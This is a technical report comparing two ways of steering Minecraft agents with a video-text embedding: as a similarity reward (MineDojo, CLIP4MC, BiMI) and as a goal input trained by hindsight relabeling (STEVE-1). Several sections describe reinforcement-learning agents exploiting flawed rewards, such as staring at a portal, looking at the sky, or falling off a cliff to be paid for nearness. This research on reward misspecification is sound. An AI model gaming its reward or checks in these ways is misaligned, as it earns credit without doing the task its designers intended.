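# Video-text embeddings as goals for instruction-following agents, compared with similarity rewards

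## How one video-text embedding can serve as a reward or as a goal

A video-text contrastive model is a pair of neural networks, one for video and one for text, trained together so that a clip and its matching text get nearby vectors and mismatched pairs get distant ones. One obvious use is search, where software returns the clips whose vectors are closest to the vector of a typed phrase. Designers can also use the model to direct an artificial agent, in two quite different ways. They can use the closeness between the agent's recent video and a written instruction as a reward, which training tries to increase. Or they can give the agent a vector as a description of the behavior they want, and train it to match whatever description it gets.

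The main example of the input method is STEVE-1, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and follows short instructions given as text or a video clip. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) built it from two existing models, a video-text contrastive model called MineCLIP and a behavior model called VPT.

### Policies, rewards and imitation

A policy is the part of an agent that chooses actions. It takes the agent's observations so far and returns a probability for each available action. In reinforcement learning, the designer conveys the desired behavior only through a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens when the agent tries different actions. The training algorithm then makes the actions that led to high numbers more likely.

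Behavioral cloning does without a reward. It needs recordings of someone acting, with the actions included, and it fits the policy to them by ordinary supervised learning. For a recording with observations $o_1, \dots, o_T$ and actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$, training minimizes

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\theta$ its adjustable parameters. The loss falls when the policy gives high probability to the key the player really pressed. Whether pressing it was a good idea never comes into it.

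Minecraft suits both kinds of training, for different reasons. Players gather wood, dig, hunt, craft tools and build in a randomly generated 3D world made of blocks. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) chose the game for *MINEDOJO* because it has no set reward or storyline, which allows a very wide range of instructions, and because players have put an enormous amount of narrated footage online. It is also hard to learn by trial and error. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used a human player's controls, mouse and keyboard, at 20 actions per second. With those controls, a player already facing a tree needs 60 attack actions in a row to collect one log. They put the chance that a naive random policy manages it at $(1/2)^{60}$, or about one in a billion billion.

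Imitation avoids that obstacle, but web video doesn't record which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore paid contractors to play while software logged their inputs. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action at a given moment from the frames before and after it. Seeing the later frames makes this much easier than predicting what a player will do next. The model got 90.6% of keypresses right on held-out contractor play. The team then ran it on about 70,000 hours of web video, filtered from some 270,000, and trained a policy to imitate the inferred actions.

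The resulting model, VPT, chops trees, crafts planks, swims, hunts animals and loots villages, but in an hour of play it crafts only 0.19 crafting tables on average, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. The base model also takes no instructions. In a forest, it does roughly what the players in its data tended to do in forests. This default behavior is useful because it includes the 60-step habit that random exploration would never find, but it also competes with any instruction that someone later tries to add.

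### How MineCLIP gets its vectors

An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from some input, here 512 numbers for a clip or for a sentence. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings $u$ and $w$ is cosine similarity,

$$\mathrm{sim}(u, w) = \frac{u \cdot w}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The numbers mean nothing until training has arranged them.

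Fan and colleagues trained MineCLIP on narrated YouTube videos. They collected more than 730,000 videos, totaling 33 years of footage, and searched the transcripts for the names of Minecraft's creatures, blocks and items. This gave 640,000 stretches of text. They picked a random moment in each stretch and cut a video clip around it. The clips are 16 seconds long according to the paper's main text, but 8 to 16 seconds according to its appendix. The model receives 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip.

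An image encoder, initialized with the weights of OpenAI's image-text model CLIP, turns each of 16 video frames into a vector of 512 numbers. An aggregator then merges these vectors into one, and a small adapter refines the result. Fan and colleagues trained one aggregator that averages the vectors and another that passes them through a two-layer transformer, a network whose attention mechanism lets each frame's representation depend on the rest of the sequence. The transformer version is slower but generally gave a better reward signal. CLIP's own text encoder processes the text. The team retrained only the last two layers of each encoder.

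The training objective is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced. Take a batch of $N$ matching pairs, with clip embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_N$ and text embeddings $t_1, \dots, t_N$. In the two-way form common for video and text, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(v_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\mathrm{sim}(v_i,t_j)/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(v_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\mathrm{sim}(v_j,t_i)/\tau}}\right].$$

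The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right text for clip $i$ out of all the texts in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right clip for text $i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) also defines the score as cosine similarity divided by a temperature. The objective favors any feature that helps distinguish the true partner from the others in the batch.

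The training objective constrains the differences between similarities but not their overall level. For example, if a clip has similarity 0.30 with its own transcript and 0.20 with each of three others, and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.05, the right transcript gets a probability of about 71%. Adding 0.10 to all four similarities leaves that probability unchanged. A similarity of 0.30 between an agent's video and "chop a tree" therefore does not by itself mean that the agent did any chopping.

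What it does mean follows from a result of van den Oord and colleagues. They showed that the best possible score under InfoNCE is proportional to a ratio of probabilities, which for clips and text reads

$$e^{\mathrm{sim}(v,t)/\tau} \;\propto\; \frac{p(v \mid t)}{p(v)}.$$

The ratio measures how much more common this footage is under this narration than in Minecraft videos at large. A real network only approximates it, and even a perfect one would measure an association between pictures and talk. For example, when a player walks up to an oak and says it is time to get some wood, the footage is already associated with "chop a tree" before the axe has touched anything.

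### What the vector can and cannot hold

The vector can hold whatever is visible in 16 frames and helps to match clips with what narrators say about them. This includes animals, terrain, buildings, tools in the hand and the activities players tend to name. Because the text encoder accepts any sentence, nobody has to list the tasks beforehand. The vector can't hold information that is missing from those frames. If the agent picked up a log a minute ago and nothing on the screen shows it, the vector won't include the log, however much the model is trained.

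Even when narration describes what is on screen, the timing is often off. MineCLIP's method for cutting clips follows *VideoCLIP*, in which Xu, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) noted that people seldom talk and act at the same moment. A cook may mention fried rice some time before it appears in the wok, for example. Xu and colleagues therefore let clip and text overlap loosely instead of forcing identical start and end times. This makes the words and the relevant pictures more likely to end up in the same pair, but gives the model less information about when the event took place.

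Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, examined the same YouTube database and found many clips unrelated to their transcripts, along with badly recognized speech. Since Fan and colleagues never released their exact 640,000 pairs, Jiang and colleagues drew a random sample of the same size and trained MineCLIP's architecture on it. On held-out pairs, the resulting model ranked the right transcript first for 11.1% of clips and in the top ten for 32.4%. This is far better than guessing among the thousands of candidates in the test set, but the embedding is still far from specifying exactly what happened in a clip.

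The mismatched transcripts in contrastive training matter as much as the matching ones. For a clip of tree-chopping, the other transcripts in the batch are mostly about sheep, caves or house-building, so the model can rule them out just by recognizing a tree. The batch rarely includes a transcript about someone who stands in front of a tree without chopping it. *ViTAL-X* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) argues that this problem applies to contrastive video-text training in general. Random negatives differ in background, objects and actors, so a model can reduce the loss using static cues without learning what moves where. *ViTAL-X* addresses this by creating hard negatives, for instance by playing a clip backwards and rewriting its caption to match.

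Jiang and colleagues also found that MineCLIP's score was similarly high whenever the creature or object named in the prompt was in view, and was a poor measure of progress on the task.

The averaging variant also ignores the order of frames, because the mean of 16 frame vectors is the same in any order. If a clip of someone breaking a log is reversed, so that the log appears out of thin air, both versions get the same vector. The attention variant can tell them apart in principle, but whether it learns to depends on whether frame order helps it match videos to text during training. With easy negatives, it may not.

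Video models can be sensitive to the order of events, though. *Dynamic Reflections* (2025) found that video and text representations matched less well when a caption listed the same events in a different order, and the drop was largest for the video models that matched text best. The language models in that study were often less sensitive to order, treating a sentence rather like a bag of words, at least in their shallower layers. A better video encoder could therefore represent more about sequence than MineCLIP's does, but a written instruction can use that information only if the text encoder represents it too.

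Another mismatch affects STEVE-1 in particular. MineCLIP learned from frames half a second to a second apart, while STEVE-1's goal clips are 16 consecutive frames at 20 per second, or 0.8 seconds. Breaking a log takes about three seconds of steady hitting, so a training clip can show the whole chop, but a goal clip can show little more than a quarter of it. Compared with the training data, the goal clip must also look like very slow motion.

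### "Chop a tree" as a reward and as a goal

Write $E_v$ for the video encoder and $E_t$ for the text encoder. To use the model as a reward, the designer embeds the sentence "chop a tree" once. As the agent plays, MineCLIP embeds its latest 16 frames, $v_t$, and the similarity between the two vectors becomes the reward at that step. Training looks for the policy that maximizes the expected total,

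$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, \mathrm{sim}\big(E_v(v_t),\, E_t(\text{chop a tree})\big)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Fan and colleagues trained their agents in this way, with some processing of the raw score, on a dozen tasks. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) lists their work among several attempts to use CLIP-type models as reward functions, some of them for simulated robots.

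To use the model as a goal, the designer gives the policy an extra input $z$, so that it becomes $\pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, z)$, a goal-conditioned policy. Lifshitz and colleagues start from VPT and continue with behavioral cloning on recorded play, where $z$ is the embedding of something that really happened a little later in the same recording. The loss is the cloning loss from above with $z$ added:

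$$-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, z).$$

The policy is trained without computing similarity scores. After training, a user can ask it to chop down a tree by embedding a clip of tree-chopping (a visual goal). The user can also write the request as a sentence (a text goal), and a small additional model, the prior, turns the sentence's text embedding into a plausible video embedding.

| | Similarity as reward | Embedding as goal |
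|---|---|---|
| What the policy learns | To behave in ways that score high on the training instructions | To act as players did on the way to a clip like the one in $z$ |
| Data for the policy | The agent's own play, which MineCLIP scores step by step | Recorded play with actions, each stretch paired with a clip from its own future |
| Where a person's intention enters | Before training, in the sentence that defines the reward | After training, in the clip or sentence that someone picks |
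| What can raise the training objective | Any behavior with a high score, whether or not anyone has done it before | Better prediction of actions in the recordings |

The last row matters most. When the embedding is used as a reward, the policy can explore behavior that no YouTuber ever filmed, and training will reinforce that behavior if MineCLIP scores it highly. Cloning would not teach the policy to stand near a tree in a strange way, even if that would get a high similarity score, unless players in the recordings did it too.

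STEVE-1 differs from Fan and colleagues' agent in the source of its learning signal, not in receiving an embedding as input. Fan and colleagues' policy also receives the MineCLIP embedding of its instruction, because one network has to handle several tasks. The reward and the goal also carry different amounts of information. Similarity reduces the comparison between a clip and a sentence to one number, whereas a goal-conditioned policy receives all 512 numbers in the embedding and can respond to any that training has made useful.

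Comparing the two published agents does not cleanly test reward against goal, because the agents differ in other ways. Fan and colleagues gave theirs 89 discrete actions, plus a compass, coordinates and a readout of the surrounding blocks. For tasks with a clear success condition, they also added a bonus for meeting it. STEVE-1 receives pixels and acts through a mouse and keyboard, but it starts from a model trained to imitate 70,000 hours of play. If one agent chops more wood than the other, any of these differences may be the reason.

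This report distinguishes two kinds of failure. Misspecification is a mismatch between the goal or reward given to the system and what the person wanted. For example, if the reward for "chop a tree" is high whenever a trunk fills the screen, a policy can maximize it by standing in front of a tree without chopping. Goal misgeneralization is competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new situation, even though the training signal was correct in the situations seen during training. For example, a policy trained only in forests, where every upright column of wood is a tree, might chop at a porch post when it reaches a village. Its reward may have been correct throughout training, but nothing in the forests distinguished trees from other wooden columns.

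Similarity rewards can be misspecified because of false positives, which are behaviors close to the instruction in embedding space that do not fulfil it. A policy trained with the embedding as a goal input does not search for false positives during training, which is a real advantage, but its goal vector comes from the same encoder. If a clip of someone chopping a tree and a clip of someone facing one get almost the same embedding, a similarity reward will reinforce either behavior, and a goal-conditioned policy cannot distinguish the two from $z$. STEVE-1 also uses the similarity score to assemble data for the prior and in part of its evaluation. It is therefore unclear whether goal conditioning avoids the score's faults or only moves them into the choice of goal, the translation from text, the behavior inherited from VPT or the measure of success.

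## What goes wrong when similarity is the reward

Contrastive training leaves the overall level of MineCLIP's similarities free, so the raw score makes an awkward reward. Fan and colleagues therefore compared each instruction with a set of alternatives. For "shear a sheep", these could include "milk a cow", "hunt a cow" and "hunt a sheep". MineCLIP then returns a probability $P_{G,t}$ that the agent's latest 16 frames match the instruction $G$ and not one of the others. With $N$ prompts in all, the reward at step $t$ is

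$$r_t = \max\left(P_{G,t} - \tfrac{1}{N},\; 0\right),$$

where $1/N$ is the probability that blind guessing would give. With four prompts, a probability of 0.40 earns 0.15, and a probability of 0.20 earns nothing.

With this small correction, agents milked a cow in 64.5% of test episodes and hunted one in 83.5%. Agents trained on the raw probability milked a cow in only 8.6% and never managed to hunt one. The raw probability gives the agent a small reward at every step whatever it does, which may weaken the incentive to finish.

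Targets that stay put caused a different problem. When the task was to find a portal to the Nether, one of the game's other worlds, a reward for the probability itself could leave the agent staring at the portal without moving closer. For such tasks the team rewarded the change in probability instead:

$$r_t = P_{G,t} - P_{G,t-1}.$$

With this version of the reward, the agent no longer earns anything for staring steadily at its target. But it did badly with farm animals (7.6% success at milking a cow, 0% at hunting one), perhaps because the agent loses reward when an animal wanders out of view. Whoever chose the reward for each group of tasks therefore had to know whether the target would move.

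### MineDojo's agent on twelve tasks

Fan and colleagues trained three agents on four tasks each, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agents started with the right tool in hand, such as a bucket, shears or a sword. In eight of the tasks the game itself can confirm success, and the agents got a bonus for succeeding on top of the MineCLIP reward. For comparison, the team trained other agents on a hand-written reward, which used simulator data such as the distance to the animal or whether a blow had landed, and others on the success bonus alone. These are the percentages of test episodes that ended in success:

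| Task | MineCLIP reward plus bonus | Hand-written reward | Bonus alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 48.3 | 0.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 52.3 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 41.9 | 0.3 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 87.5 | 47.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

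The agents clearly learned things from MineCLIP's reward that they could not learn from the bonus alone, but Fan and colleagues are too generous in calling it comparable to the hand-written rewards. They rely on a paired t-test over the eight tasks, which found no significant difference (p = 0.40), but a test on eight pairs can easily miss a large difference. The average was 37% with MineCLIP's reward and 45% with the hand-written rewards, and the gap was more than 30 points on both sheep tasks. Results also varied widely between training runs.

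Agents rewarded using OpenAI's original CLIP, without any Minecraft training, scored 0% on all eight tasks. These included the spider fight, where the bonus alone had reached 47.8%, so a bad similarity reward can be worse than none.

In the other four tasks, the game can't confirm success. MineCLIP was the only source of reward, and the team also used it to decide whether the agents had succeeded. By that standard, the agents succeeded 37.4% of the time at finding a portal, 33.4% at finding an ocean, 91.6% at digging a hole and 97.6% at laying carpet.

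To test how well MineCLIP detects success, Fan and colleagues had people put together 100 successful and 100 failed trajectories for each task. They averaged the MineCLIP reward over each trajectory and set a cutoff between the two clusters of averages. They then computed the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted trajectories that succeeded) with recall (the share of successful trajectories that were accepted). The score was at least 97.4 out of 100 on every task. On YouTube clips of more complex activities, it ranged from 63.7 for building a house to 95.9 for riding a minecart.

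Fan and colleagues' policy received the instruction's embedding as an input, but Lifshitz and colleagues note that it failed to generalize beyond its original tasks without further training on the MineCLIP reward. Fan and colleagues' own results support this. They trained a single agent for all 12 tasks by having it imitate successful episodes from the earlier training, then gave it two new instructions. It hunted a pig in 1.3% of episodes and harvested spider string in 1.6%. The text encoder could embed the new instructions, but the policy had only learned to act on the embeddings of the original 12. After more reinforcement learning on the MineCLIP reward, the success rates rose to 46.0% and 36.5%.

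### MineCLIP rewards the sight of the target

The staring agent fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that MineCLIP's score is high whenever the named creature or object is in view. This is a problem in hunting, because the animal runs away after the first blow and the agent has to chase it. A reward that is about the same at ten blocks as at two gives the agent little reason to move closer.

Jiang and colleagues also found that an agent trained with the official MineCLIP to hunt a chicken tended to keep looking at the sky, and its success rate was 0%. They blame mismatched clips and transcripts in the YouTube data. When they retrained MineCLIP on cleaned data and used it to train an agent, the success rate was 15.3%.

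Their proposed remedy, CLIP4MC, uses the apparent size of the target as a stand-in for progress, on the assumption that an agent gets closer to its target as it nears completion. They modified MineCLIP's image encoder to produce a vector for each patch of a frame, which lets them locate the named creature and estimate how much of the frame it fills. They first tried giving clips with small targets less weight in training. That didn't work, because the model still learned to separate matching pairs from mismatched ones. So they corrupted the labels on purpose. If the target fills a fraction $s$ of the frame, and $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$, training swaps the matching clip for a mismatched one with probability

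$$P_{\text{swap}} = 0.5\,\max\left(1 - \frac{s}{\tau},\; 0\right).$$

A target at half the threshold size leads to a swap a quarter of the time, and a barely visible one almost half the time. The model therefore learns to give lower similarity to clips where the target is far away.

With the CLIP4MC reward, agents successfully hunted cows in 39.8% of episodes, compared with 11.6% with the official MineCLIP. The success rates were 45.9% and 28.5% for sheep, 30.6% and 1.5% for pigs, and 26.1% and 0% for chickens. Retraining on cleaned data without the swaps gave results in between for all four animals. On milking and shearing, which don't require a chase, the three models performed about equally well. In a sample of 5,000 steps from a cow hunt, the correlation between the reward and the logarithm of the cow's size was 0.62 with the official model and 0.81 with CLIP4MC.

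However, CLIP4MC gives a high score to an agent that stands right in front of a cow, because the cow looks large, even if the agent hasn't killed it. The reward for the kill comes from the game's success bonus, which Jiang and colleagues also used. Their remedy makes the reward more informative as the agent approaches the target, but the reward still doesn't measure whether the agent carried out the instruction.

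The success rates are also hard to compare across papers. Fan and colleagues' MineCLIP agents succeeded 83.5% of the time at hunting cows and 12.1% at shearing sheep. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, which used different prompts and training setups, the official MineCLIP succeeded 11.6% of the time at hunting cows and 73.2% at shearing sheep.

Jiang and colleagues also found that a model can be better at matching clips with text and still be a worse reward. When they skipped the data-cleaning step that selects clips with large targets, the model ranked the right transcript first slightly more often (12.7% of clips against 12.4%). But halfway through training, agents using this model hunted a cow in 0.7% of episodes, against 15.6% with the full cleaning. By the end the gap had narrowed to 12.1% against 17.3%, with large uncertainty, and for shearing, agents did better without the step.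 This is weak evidence, but the hunting result makes sense because recognizing the cow is often enough to match a clip with its text.

### Measurement error and the search for it

These examples show two problems. The first is measurement error, which can produce false positives on any recorded clip, even when no agent is being trained. The second is that reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviors more common, including those that score highly only because of this error.

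A judge that does well on a test set can still give mostly undeserved rewards during training. Suppose it accepts 95% of successful attempts and 2% of failed ones. On a test set with equal numbers of both, about 98% of the attempts it accepts are real successes. But if a beginner succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the judge will accept about 20 failures along with that one success, so fewer than 5% of the rewards are deserved. This happens because successes are rare, even before the agent starts to exploit the judge's errors. Training then reinforces whatever the agent did in those 21 or so attempts. If some kind of failure reliably passes, the agent will produce more of it, and the 2% error rate measured on the test set will no longer apply.

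One step in Fan and colleagues' training procedure could strengthen this effect. To save computation, they stored good episodes in a buffer and regularly trained the policy to imitate them. An episode qualified if it succeeded or if its total reward was far enough above average. For the four tasks where MineCLIP was the only source of reward, the threshold was half a standard deviation above average. The agent could therefore be trained to imitate a failed episode that had a high score.

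For the same reason, the near-perfect agreement with human judges is limited evidence that MineCLIP's score is a reliable reward. It measures MineCLIP's error on 200 fixed trajectories per task, but doesn't show how often the score is wrong on the trajectories that a policy finds by trying to increase it.

### What false positives do to learning

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied both faults outside MineDojo. It used three games with rare rewards: Crafter, a two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft; the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*; and a Minigrid task in which the agent must touch objects in a given order. In each game, the agent followed a written list of instructions, and a version of CLIP fine-tuned on expert play scored its progress by cosine similarity. One reward model took only the latest frame as input, while the other took a stretch of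 play.

The team first tested the similarity measure on its own. They took matching pairs of trajectories and instructions and altered them so that they no longer matched, for instance by playing the frames backwards or changing "do" to "do not do". They also joined two tasks together and then swapped their order, or cut one out, in either the video or the text. The similarity scores stayed high, even though the team had used similar mismatched pairs as negative examples in fine-tuning.

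Agents trained with similarity rewards did worse in all three games than plain PPO, which had no similarity reward. In Minigrid, for example, the two similarity rewards scored 12.4 and 19.4 on a measure that combines success rates on the individual instructions, while plain PPO scored 24.9. An agent with an exploration bonus, which rewards reaching unfamiliar observations, scored 55.5. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, however, the margins over plain PPO were tiny.

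Huang and colleagues stress that a good validation result did not prevent this. In Crafter, 98% of the pairs that one reward model accepted in validation were correct, yet its agents still did poorly. But Crafter is a weak example, because the team admits that its fixed list of instructions also hindered the agents, with no advice for one under attack by zombies. The 98% is also doubtful, since combined with the reported recall of 97% it would give an F1 score of about 0.98, but their table lists 0.85.

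To separate the effects of false positives and false negatives (correct behavior that earns no reward), they built rewards from the games' internal state, which let them control the errors. One version left out the reward at a percentage of the places where the agent should have received it. Another kept all the correct rewards and added a small one-time reward at wrong places covering the same percentage of the map. The false positives lowered the final score more. The comparison is not quite fair, because a tenth of the map contains far more places than a tenth of the places that should earn a reward.

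A second experiment, in three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, gives clearer results. Every agent in this table also had an exploration bonus:

| Instruction reward | Reached the exit | Area under the learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Correct | 100% | 0.608 |
| Also pays a little for being near a target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Pays for later instructions before earlier ones are done | 16.7% | 0.051 |

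Agents sometimes earned the reward for being near a target by falling off a cliff, because the fall took them close enough. The reward that ignored the order of instructions hurt performance the most. Agents kept trying to follow the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without first fetching the key to the door. Completing every step would still have earned them the most reward, but they rarely got that far.

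Huang and colleagues treat the agent with no instruction reward as a case of complete false negatives, and conclude that false positives are worse. But missing rewards did little harm in their experiments only because the exploration bonus could lead the agent to the exit by itself. Without the bonus, plain PPO never reached the exit, and adding the correct instruction reward raised its success rate to 100%.

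They also offer a theoretical argument, which borrows a bound from earlier work on heuristics in reinforcement learning. Treat the similarity reward as a heuristic $h(s)$, an estimate of how much reward the agent can still collect from state $s$. The true best value is $V^*(s)$, and $\tilde V^*(s)$ is the best value once the heuristic is part of the reward. The harm from a wrong heuristic is then at most proportional to

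$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is smaller the more training relies on the heuristic. The left-hand sum adds up underestimates along the path of the best policy, $\pi^*$, and that path doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. The right-hand sum adds up overestimates along the path of the agent's own policy, $\pi$. If the heuristic is suitably pessimistic, the right-hand sum is never positive. If it is too high somewhere, training can draw the agent there, and the sum can grow as the agent visits more such states. Since this is only an upper bound, it explains how false positives can be worse without proving that they always are.

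### Making the reward rarer

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI (binary mutual information), rewards the agent less often and replaces the continuous similarity score with a yes-or-no decision. They take a set of trajectories that fulfil their instructions and set a threshold $\hat q$ that about 90% of them pass. When the agent's score for an instruction passes the threshold, it gets a single reward and moves on to the next instruction. Under the older scheme, the agent could collect small rewards for the same instruction until they reached a cap.

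The mutual-information part reduces the reward for instructions that seem to succeed all the time. If $p(\ell)$ is the share of steps in the previous round of play at which instruction $\ell$ passed the threshold, the reward for trajectory $\tau$ is

$$r(\tau,\ell) = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\,p(\ell \mid \tau) \ge \hat q\,] - p(\ell),\; 0\big),$$

where $p(\ell \mid \tau)$ is the similarity score and the bracket counts as 1 if the score passes and 0 if not. If "climb the ladder" passed at 30% of steps, mostly while the agent was doing something else, passing it again earns only 0.7.

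With the reward model that looks at single frames, BiMI roughly tripled the score in Minigrid, from 12.4 to 37.5, and raised it by 14% in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In Crafter it lowered the score by 15%, although the yes-or-no reward without the frequency term had raised it by 14%. Agents in Crafter have to eat and drink repeatedly to survive, and the frequency term penalizes this repetition.

The gains are much smaller when compared with exploration alone. BiMI by itself scored below the exploration bonus in all three games. The two together scored clearly higher than the bonus alone in *Montezuma's Revenge* (0.267 against 0.174), about the same in Minigrid and much lower in Crafter. Huang and colleagues set the threshold using only correct trajectories, so it controls how many real successes go unrewarded but not how many failures are rewarded, which depends on what the agent does.

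### Asking a large model whether the task succeeded

Designers can now give a large vision-language model the whole video together with the instruction and ask whether the agent succeeded, instead of comparing two separately computed vectors. In principle, such a model can check details like order and negation, which a single similarity score tends not to reflect.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, used this kind of judge to train a robot arm on five types of task, including stacking blocks, scooping snacks and drawing a circle. The judge was Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with about four billion parameters. They found that it wasn't accurate enough without further training, so they fine-tuned it on real attempts that they had labeled as successes or failures. They also counted an attempt as a success only if the model's probability for the answer "yes" exceeded a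 threshold, and report that this substantially reduced false positives. False positives were therefore still a problem in 2026, even with a far more capable judge than MineCLIP. VLAW covers only five task types on one robot, so it can't show how common false positives are elsewhere.

Their training method also limits how much the policy can learn to exploit the judge's errors. The policy imitates attempts that the judge accepted rather than maximizing the probability of a "yes", and the team repeated the whole process only twice. Even so, any failed attempt that the judge accepts becomes training data.

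Simulated video adds a source of false positives that no judge can catch by watching more carefully, because the video can show a success when the same actions would fail on the real robot. Most of the attempts in VLAW came from a world model, a network that generates video of what would happen if the robot took certain actions. Guo and colleagues tested the world model on 50 real interactions, 20 of which had failed. When they had fine-tuned it only on expert demonstrations, it generated a success for 11 of the 20 failures. After they added the robot's own attempts, including failed ones, to the training data, this fell to 1 of the 20.

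The full method raised the success rate by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy, and Guo and colleagues attribute 11.6 points to the generated attempts. A strict threshold also rejects some real successes, but this does little harm because the world model can always generate more attempts.

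## Training a policy to reach embedded goals by hindsight relabeling

A similarity reward depends on a judgment about whether the agent followed the instruction, and that judgment can be wrong. Hindsight relabeling avoids the judgment by choosing the goal after play has been recorded. The designer picks a moment in the recording and treats the steps before it as a successful attempt to reach it, because they did lead to that moment.

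### The recordings behind STEVE-1

Lifshitz and colleagues used 54 million frames, roughly a month of continuous play. About 39 million came from Baker and colleagues' contractors, who had 10 to 20 minutes to build a house from scratch, build one from random starting materials, or obtain a diamond pickaxe.

The other 15 million frames come from VPT models playing on their own. The team wanted examples of an agent abruptly changing what it is doing, because these make the final agent easier to redirect. At each step, there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching to another of five VPT models and a 1 in 750 chance of turning the agent by a random angle. At 20 steps per second, that is a switch about every 50 seconds and a turn about every 38. Baker and colleagues had trained two of the five models further with reinforcement learning, so rewards shaped some of the data, although STEVE-1's own training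 uses no rewards.

### Relabeling a stretch of play by hand

Training works on stretches of 640 steps, or 32 seconds. Starting from the first step, the algorithm jumps ahead by a random number of steps between 15 and 200, then jumps again from there, until it reaches the end. Each landing point becomes a goal for all the steps since the previous one. If the landing points are $i_1 < i_2 < \dots$, with $i_0 = 0$ just before the first step, the goal at step $t$ is

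$$z_t = E_v(o_{i_j-15}, \dots, o_{i_j}) \quad \text{for } i_{j-1} < t \le i_j,$$

where $E_v$ is MineCLIP's video encoder. In other words, the goal is the embedding of the 16 frames that end at the next landing point. Lifshitz and colleagues call this packed hindsight relabeling, because it packs several goals into one training sequence. The policy therefore gets practice with goals that change during play.

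In a shorter stretch of 300 steps, a player walks to a tree (steps 1–90), chops until a log breaks off (91–150), picks it up (151–165), walks to a clearing (166–230) and digs (231–300). If the random jumps are 120, 45 and 135 steps, the goals are at steps 120, 165 and 300. Another draw might give jumps of 75, 180 and 45, with goals at steps 75, 255 and 300.

| Steps | What the player does | Goal clip, first draw | Goal clip, second draw |
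|---|---|---|---|
| 1–75 | Walks toward the tree | Hitting the trunk (105–120) | Walking toward the tree (60–75) |
| 76–120 | Arrives and starts chopping | Hitting the trunk (105–120) | Digging (240–255) |
| 121–165 | Finishes chopping, takes the log | Taking the log (150–165) | Digging (240–255) |
| 166–255 | Walks to the clearing, starts digging | Digging (285–300) | Digging (240–255) |
| 256–300 | Digs | Digging (285–300) | Digging (285–300) |

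The first draw gives the policy useful examples, such as walking toward a tree before a clip of someone hitting it. The second draw pairs all of the chopping with a clip of digging, although the chopping did not cause the digging. With enough recordings this partly averages out, because players do many different things after they chop a tree. But the algorithm cannot distinguish steps that led to the goal from steps that merely came before it.

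### Adding the goal to VPT

VPT first turns each frame into a feature vector $x_t$. A transformer then combines the features of recent frames and predicts the next action. STEVE-1 changes the features before they enter the transformer:

$$x_t \;\to\; x_t + W z_t + b,$$

where training learns the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$. The rest of the network keeps VPT's design, and training continues from VPT's weights with the goal-conditioned cloning loss given earlier. Each prediction depends on earlier goals as well as the current one, because the transformer's memory contains features to which the model has already added them.

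Training omits the goal with 10% probability, so the same network also learns to predict what players do without a specified goal. Classifier-free guidance needs this prediction at run time. Without guidance, a model trained with the goal always present did slightly better on a few measures than one trained with omissions.

The main training run covered 160 million frames, or just under three passes through the data. Lifshitz and colleagues put the compute cost at $60, based on renting an eight-GPU machine for 12 hours at Amazon's discounted spot rate in May 2023. This excludes the cost of training VPT and MineCLIP and of paying the contractors. The run added about 1% to the compute already used for VPT.

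### What the loss teaches

If the policy fits the data perfectly, it reproduces how often players took each action when a clip like $z$ followed. Bayes' rule splits this into two factors:

$$\pi(a \mid o, z) \;\propto\; p(z \mid o, a)\; p(a \mid o).$$

The right-hand factor is how often players take action $a$ in this situation, regardless of their goal, and the left-hand factor is how often the clip follows that action. Suppose that 20% of players in a meadow turn toward a nearby tree and 80% walk on. A clip of chopping follows for half of those who turn and 5% of those who walk on. Given a chopping clip as its goal, the policy turns toward the tree with probability $0.10/(0.10+0.04)$, or about 71%.

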